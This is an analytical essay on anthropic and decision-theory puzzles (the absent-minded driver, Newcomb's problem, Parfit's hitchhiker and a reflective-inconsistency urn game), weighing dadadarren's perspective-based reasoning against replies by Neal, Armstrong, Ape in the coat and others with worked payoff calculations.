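To dadadarren, a puzzle about a forgetful driver is evidence that self-locating probabilities lead to bad decisions. The driver will pass two intersections, X and then Y, which look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. The payoff is 0 for leaving the road at X, 4 for leaving at Y, and 1 for driving past both. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is about 1.33.

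Now he arrives at an intersection and wonders which one it is. Let α be the probability that it is X. His expected payoff then seems to be

α[4p(1 − p) + p²] + (1 − α)[4(1 − p) + p]

He reaches X on every trip and Y on a fraction p of trips, so α should be 1/(1 + p). If he treats α as fixed while he looks for the best p, and then requires that α = 1/(1 + p), he gets p = 4/9, which would lower his average to about 1.19. In *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, dadadarren (2021) argues that the mistake is using α, because "This is X" has no probability, and that the driver should keep to 2/3 because he has learned nothing new by arriving.

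Neither reason is secure. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, hold that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives. The same three game theorists also have a solution to the driver's problem that keeps α. At each intersection, the driver controls only what he does there, though he knows that he will do the same at the other one. Say he continues with probability q at the other intersection. Continuing at X is then worth 4 − 3q more than leaving, and continuing at Y is worth 3 less. Since he reaches Y only q times for every time he reaches X, he is indifferent when

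(4 − 3q) − 3q = 0

which gives q = 2/3, the original plan. The sum that led to 4/9 counted the choice at Y twice, once as part of what the driver decides at X and again when he gets to Y. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explain, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein had shown that this holds generally for agents who face the same choice more than once without knowing it. The best advance plan is always one that CDT can endorse, provided the agent has thirder-style beliefs about where they are.

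dadadarren's harder case has three intersections. Leaving at the first pays 7, at the second 0 and at the third 22, and driving past them all pays 2. The best plan is to leave at once and take the 7. Continuing with probability 1/2 pays only 6.5 on average, but it is another stable choice, in the sense that a driver who expects to do it at the other intersections has no reason to do anything else at this one. If he works out his expected payoff on arrival, using probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for the three places, he gets 50/7, or about 7.14. That is more than 7, so why doesn't he switch? Aumann and colleagues say that he can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage. dadadarren found this ad hoc, and objected that nobody could ever collect an average of 50/7.

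Two commenters, Measure and JBlack, explained where such figures come from. Measure ran the two-intersection version many times and found that a driver at Y "shares" his payoff with the same driver earlier at X. JBlack described the higher figure as an average over decisions instead of trips. Eight typical trips in the harder case show the effect:

| Where the trip ends | Trips | Payoff each | Intersections reached |
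|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Leaves at the second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaves at the third | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Drives past all three | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The payoffs add up to 52, or 6.5 per trip. But the driver reaches 14 intersections, and if he counts a trip's payoff at each one, the 22 counts three times and the total is 100, which gives an average of 50/7. JBlack noted that this would be the right average in another game, where a lottery places a different selfish driver at each intersection and every driver who makes a decision gets paid. dadadarren agreed that the probabilities would be valid there, because a lottery assigns the places. He still thought that a genuine expected payoff ought to be worth maximising. The table seems to me a sufficient answer, since it shows that the 50/7 comes from double counting, without settling whether "this is X" has a probability.

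### Predicting an agent and deciding as one

The driver's two decisions match only because his memory is bad. As *absent minded driver dilemma* points out, no outsider is predicting him. Newcomb's problem adds a very good predictor. You can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Under CDT, you should take both, because your choice can't change their contents. People who take only the opaque box generally leave much richer, and critics blame CDT for leaving the decision-maker out of its model of the world.

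dadadarren regards this omission as correct. You can study a Plinko board, a pegboard with a ball bouncing down it, and predict where the ball will land, but it would be absurd to say that the board decides. If we study a person in the same way, we can predict which boxes they will take, and from that perspective they don't decide either. Deciding belongs to the first-person perspective, from which you can't treat your own choice as something already settled. In his view Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical only because it asks us to do both at once.

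dadadarren makes sense of the predictor from the decider's side by treating its accuracy as only a statistic. The predictor might be 90% accurate, for example, because 90% of people take one box and it always guesses "one box". You should then take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. But this predictor is wrong about everyone who takes both boxes, which makes the problem much easier. The version that troubles people is one where the predictor is right about 90% of each group, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000.

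Cooper and colleagues take almost the opposite route. They keep CDT but let the agent wonder whether it is a simulation that the predictor is running to make its forecast. In a simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. If the agent gives this a probability of 1/2, one-boxing comes out ahead by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The method requires the simulated agent to care about money that the real one will receive. It also fails in some cases where a tiny change in the agent's policy abruptly alters the prediction. The method isn't available under PBR, since "I am the simulation" is a self-locating claim. If the predictor worked by running a conscious copy of you, dadadarren's confident advice to take both boxes would also lose its basis, because you couldn't tell whether you were the real person or the copy whose choice determines what goes in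 the box.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the conflict is between perspectives at two different times. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver who reads people well will take you to town only if he believes you will pay him on arrival. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing, so under CDT you should keep your money. dadadarren says that when the driver asks whether you will pay, you are only forecasting what a later self will do, and that refusing is rational once you reach town. The two perspectives don't contradict each other, but a follower of CDT who forecasts honestly will answer "no" and be left in the desert.

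dadadarren accepts precommitment as a solution. If you can bind yourself before the predictor examines you, or before the driver asks, you make the real decision at a moment that nobody is analysing. Under CDT, you should then bind yourself to taking one box and to paying the driver. dadadarren compares this to asking what kind of brain you should design to do well in Newcomb experiments, rather than what you should do when you face the boxes.

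One commenter thought people could agree that we want to build a machine that performs well, but added that this takes more than a good procedure for each separate moment. The designer has to say which moments count and how to weigh them, and PBR does not do this for a selfish agent whose successors have different interests. In benjamincosman's second game, a designer who wanted the four copies to do well could simply tell them all to say "I am not LR" and accept that one of them will get nothing.

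## Why the group's plan and the individual's reasoning seem to conflict

A plan that suits a group can look like a mistake to each member once the game has begun. This can happen to twenty ordinary people drawing balls from an urn, without any clones or amnesia.

### The urn game

One urn holds 18 green balls and 2 red ones, and another holds 2 green and 18 red. The organisers choose an urn at random. Twenty players each draw and keep one ball from it, without showing it to anyone. Everyone with a green ball then decides whether to accept a bet. If they all accept, the group wins $1 for each green ball and loses $3 for each red one, and the players share the result equally. If any of them refuses, no money changes hands. The players can agree on a plan beforehand, but they can't communicate once the draw begins.

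When every green-holder accepts, the group wins 18 − 6 = $12 with the mostly green urn and loses 54 − 2 = $52 with the mostly red one. On average it gets

0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 = −$20

so the players agree to refuse. Then you draw a green ball. You were nine times as likely to do so from the mostly green urn, so your probability for that urn rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The other green-holders are in exactly your position, you think, and will decide as you do. If so, accepting is worth

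0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60

to the group, and refusing is worth nothing. But every green-holder can do this sum in every round, and a group that acts on it loses an average of $20 a round. The players could have foreseen all this when they made their plan, which makes it a case of reflective inconsistency.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, posed the problem in *Outlawing Anthropics* (2009). An unknown binary digit of pi decides whether 18 copies of one person wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones, or the reverse, and the copies in green rooms vote on the bet. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent who updates on the colour of the room would want to change itself to stop doing so. An updateless agent avoids the conflict by choosing, before any evidence comes in, the policy with the best expected result and then sticking to it.

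A commenter called Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with people drawing marbles, and the conflict remained, which makes it hard to blame anthropic reasoning. As Ape in the coat (2023) notes in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, if the conflict is a reason not to update on a room, it is equally a reason not to update on a marble, which would mean giving up ordinary probability theory. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* adds that an update rule can be justified as a way of forming beliefs even if it works badly with a particular decision theory. Updateless choice, as a rule for action, is compatible with both points. A player can believe with probability 0.9 that the urn is mostly green and still follow the policy of refusing.

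### dadadarren's four questions

In *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* (January 2024), dadadarren breaks the puzzle into four questions that he considers easy. In Question 1A, an outsider must decide how probable the mostly green urn is, and whether to take a bet that wins $12 if it is that urn and loses $52 if it is the other. The answers are 0.5 and no. In 1B, the outsider hears that an unspecified player has drawn green. Some player always does, so the answers stay the same.

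In Question 2A, a player considers a personal bet before the draw. The bet wins about $1 if the urn is the mostly green one and loses about $3 if it is the other. The probability of the mostly green urn is again 0.5, and the bet is again not worth taking. In 2B, the player has drawn a green ball, so the probability rises to 0.9 and the bet is worth taking. This 0.9 is consistent with PBR because the player got the ball through a real random draw.

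According to dadadarren, the paradox comes from comparing 1A with 2B and treating the difference as a contradiction. The agreement to refuse is a coordination strategy, a single plan for everyone, made from the objective perspective to maximise the combined payoff. From that perspective no player is "I", so the only new information is that someone drew green. The probability stays at 0.5 and the plan stands. The 0.9 applies to a personal strategy, in which I choose my own action and take the actions of others as given. Assuming that everyone will reason as I do then turns my personal choice into a rule for the whole group. dadadarren objects to using a forecast of the others' behaviour as if it were a plan for them, though he doesn't deny that they may reason as I do.

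He thinks this is easy to miss because the players share the result equally, which gives each of them the same interest as the group. He therefore suggests paying the whole result to the red-holders. If the same people play many rounds, they should still plan to refuse, since if everyone accepted, each would lose an average of $1 a round, as before. But under this rule a player who has drawn green has no money at stake, so a purely personal strategy allows either answer.

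This separates the two strategies clearly, but it removes what made the original game puzzling. In the original, a green-holder's payoff is always a twentieth of the group's, so whatever is best for one is best for the other. The conflict also arises in Yudkowsky's version where the agents care only about how many paperclips exist. So the difference between the strategies must come from what is held fixed in each, not from selfishness.

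### What one player can change

dadadarren told a commenter that if all the others accept, a green-holder should use 0.9 and accept too, whereas someone using 0.5 would refuse and earn less. He gave no calculation, but one is easy to add. Suppose the other nineteen always accept when they hold green. If you do the same, the group averages −$20 a round. If you refuse whenever you hold green, the bet still goes ahead in the rounds where you draw red. You draw red from the mostly green urn in 1/20 of all rounds and from the mostly red one in 9/20, so the average is

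1/20 × 12 − 9/20 × 52 = −$22.80

Accepting is therefore better by $2.80 a round, which you can calculate before the draw by giving each urn a probability of 0.5. After you draw green, the advantage doubles to $5.60, because you draw green in only half the rounds. Updating from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change your best reply.

This supports dadadarren's claim that the group's plan and the personal strategy answer different questions. The plan sets everybody's action, while the strategy sets only yours. But he is wrong that a player using 0.5 would refuse, and the conflict can be explained without a change of perspective.

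If the others all refuse, your answer makes no difference, since there are always at least two green balls. So everyone refusing and everyone accepting are both stable, but everyone is better off if all refuse. In a footnote, dadadarren discusses the bad outcome, where players can correctly expect one another to accept, and each choose the best reply, yet end up worse off. He attributes this to a failure to cooperate and sees no inconsistency in it. The failure is milder than in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other, because here nobody gains by breaking an agreement to refuse while the others keep it.

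Another commenter explained the tempting +$5.60 by following one player through 100 rounds in which every green-holder accepts. With the group's winnings filled in, the count looks like this:

| The player's ball | Urn | Rounds | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Mostly green | 45 | +$540 |
| Green | Mostly red | 5 | −$260 |
| Red | Mostly green | 5 | +$60 |
| Red | Mostly red | 45 | −$2,340 |
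| All rounds | | 100 | −$2,000 |

In the 50 rounds where she holds green, the group makes $280, or $5.60 a round. In the other 50, the rest of the group bets without her and loses $2,280. Every player's record follows the same pattern. A winning round counts as a "green" round for 18 people and a losing one for only two, so averaging over green-holders counts each win nine times as often as each loss. The forgetful driver's 50/7 came from a similar overcount.

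Yudkowsky reports a correction suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is to divide the responsibility. One of 18 green-holders takes credit for 1/18 of the $12, and one of two takes the blame for half of the $52:

0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2

This leads to the right choice while keeping 0.9. But if you knew that the others would accept no matter what happened, the sum would still be −$2, and refusing would be a mistake.

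The group would make a real profit of $280 in 100 rounds if it named one player in advance, let her decide alone when she drew green, and didn't bet when she drew red. She should then accept the bet, using a probability of 0.9. An outsider could do equally well. A commenter imagined one who asks whether a person of a certain height and hair colour, with a mole on the left cheek, has drawn green, knowing that exactly one player fits the description. If the answer is yes, the outsider should enforce the bet on the group's behalf. dadadarren replied only that he rejected the theory of anthropic reasoning behind the example. Yet Gao's paper also lets an experimenter update on a day picked in advance. Singling out one player independently of the draw seems to justify 0.9, and saying "I" is only one way to do that.

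### If the players can choose differently

The statistician Radford Neal (2023), in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, keeps standard probability and drops the assumption that all green-holders choose alike. One green-holder can block the bet but can't make it happen. Suppose each of the others accepts with probability p, independently. There are 17 other green-holders with the mostly green urn and one with the mostly red, so accepting is worth

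0.9 × 12 × p¹⁷ − 0.1 × 52 × p

This is zero when p is zero and doesn't become positive until p passes about 0.955. At p = 0.9, all 17 other players accept only 17% of the time, while a single other player accepts 90% of the time. Your acceptance therefore matters mainly when the urn is mostly red, and it costs the group an average of $2.88. Players who trust the agreement have no reason to break it, and those who slightly doubt the others have a reason to refuse.

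Neal also reverses the payoffs, so that the group wins $3 for each red ball and loses $1 for each green one. If every green-holder accepts, the group now earns $20 on average, but it can earn $21.09 if each accepts with probability 0.9553. Occasional refusals block the bet more often when there are 18 green-holders, which is when it loses money. Players who assume that they must all give the same answer will miss this plan. A player who expects the others to follow it is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so standard theory allows the plan but doesn't recommend it, which Neal found a little disappointing. dadadarren isn't disappointed, because he doesn't expect a personal strategy to reproduce the group's plan.

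Ape in the coat complained that Neal had solved a more convenient problem. To show that randomising was a special trick, he proposed a version in which the bet goes ahead if even one green-holder accepts. Another commenter replied that randomising helps in that version too, and Ape in the coat conceded. If each green-holder accepts 1% of the time, the bet goes ahead in about 17% of mostly green rounds and 2% of mostly red ones, which earns the group about 48 cents a round.

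Neal shows that standard reasoning allows the players to keep their plan, but it also allows them to abandon it. The same was true of the forgetful driver with three intersections. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* compares such cases to cooperative games, in which players can settle on a stable arrangement that isn't the best available. In the urn game, everyone accepting is one such arrangement.

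Real players fall somewhere between independent and identical. Cooper and colleagues describe such cases with a function that gives another person's probability of cooperating in terms of your own. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, who has to choose twice because of an amnesia drug. Each time, the twin behaves as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea and copied the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can then assign probability 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the six simulations, and with those beliefs CDT can recommend the best advance plan. As in Newcomb's problem, PBR doesn't allow such beliefs.

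### One player with two probabilities

Ape in the coat has all the players with green balls make the same choice, but he uses two probabilities for the mostly green urn. The probability is 0.9 given that I see green, because I might have seen red, and 0.5 given that anyone sees green, because someone always does. The group's bet calls for 0.5, since whoever holds green decides on it. He then adds a private bet in which each player guesses the urn and wins or loses $10. A player with a green ball should guess "mostly green", which is worth $8 on average, and still refuse the group's bet.

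dadadarren accepts both numbers but thinks this gets the order of reasoning backwards. We should use probabilities to judge bets, he says, whereas Ape in the coat looks at the bet and then picks the probability that avoids a bad result. He also objects to replacing "I" with "a decider, who always sees green", which he compares to the self-sampling assumption.

In the comments on dadadarren's post, Ape in the coat replied that both probabilities exist before anyone offers a bet. They are answers to different questions, and the bet only determines which question matters. Similarly, someone who says the sky is blue by day and black by night isn't dodging the question of its colour. This reply answers the charge as dadadarren put it, since both probabilities follow from the rules of the draw.

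dadadarren's next example is harder to answer. You hold a green ball and learn that all the others have said yes. Ape in the coat would now use 0.9 and accept, because you have become the only decider. But the others decided too, dadadarren replied, and their answers counted as much as yours. Why should the relevant probability change? The sensible answer is that your choice no longer stands for everyone's. That is a fact about what your choice affects, and neither "I see green" nor "anyone sees green" expresses it.

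### Linked decisions

Armstrong's theory, presented in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) and *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), centres on the connection between choices. A linking is a restriction on the decisions two agents can jointly reach, such as "we will both give the same answer". It is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. Armstrong's agents adopt self-confirming linkings with anyone who would do the same. They then maximise expected utility given the linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign.

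Armstrong doesn't discuss the urn game, but his rule is easy to apply to it. He needs only one probability, 0.5 for each urn, to handle both the game and Ape in the coat's private bet, whereas Ape in the coat needs two. In the game, identical players can adopt the linking "all green-holders will answer alike". Accepting is then worth −$20, so they refuse. If the others are going to accept regardless, no linking holds, and the same 0.5 favours accepting, which is worth −$20 against −$22.80 for refusing. In the private bet, 18 of the 20 players hold the more common colour in either urn, so guessing by one's own ball earns an average of $8 each.

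It is hard to know when a linking holds. Armstrong concedes that a causal decision theorist could accuse him of bringing in evidential decision theory, and he doesn't claim that his theory is the ideal one. But he argues that a common ancestor of several agents would want them all to cooperate. The urn players have no such ancestor, but in their earlier discussion each of them wanted everyone to refuse.

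### Which perspective should a player take?

One commenter accepted dadadarren's ban on mixing perspectives but didn't know how to choose between them. He doubted that acting on 0.9 was in the player's own interest, because she also pays for the bets that go ahead when she draws red. dadadarren replied that this reasoning treats her decision as a decision for everyone, which makes it a coordination strategy, so it should use 0.5. The reply classifies the two calculations correctly but doesn't tell a player who has drawn green which one to act on.

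Another commenter pointed out that the game has no outsider who can overrule the players and asked where the second perspective came from. dadadarren answered that people who commit themselves to coordinating have in effect let an outsider choose for them. But the puzzle is whether they should keep that commitment after drawing green. There is a conflict to explain only if they can break it, and in that case PBR doesn't determine whether they should.

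Sometimes the choice of perspective doesn't matter. A commenter imagined that for every real person, ten brains with the same thoughts form by chance somewhere in the universe and vanish moments later. Should you still go to the gym? dadadarren assigns no probability to being one of those brains. A brain that is about to vanish has nothing to gain or lose, so you can ignore that possibility when choosing a personal strategy. Under a plan made for all eleven, the real person would also go to the gym.

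The urn game is equally harmless as long as the players trust one another, because a green-holder then loses nothing by refusing. If she expects the others to accept, she should accept under a personal strategy and refuse under the coordination strategy, though both are meant to increase the same pot of money. Her best action depends on whether the others will keep the agreement, and she can't learn that from either perspective.
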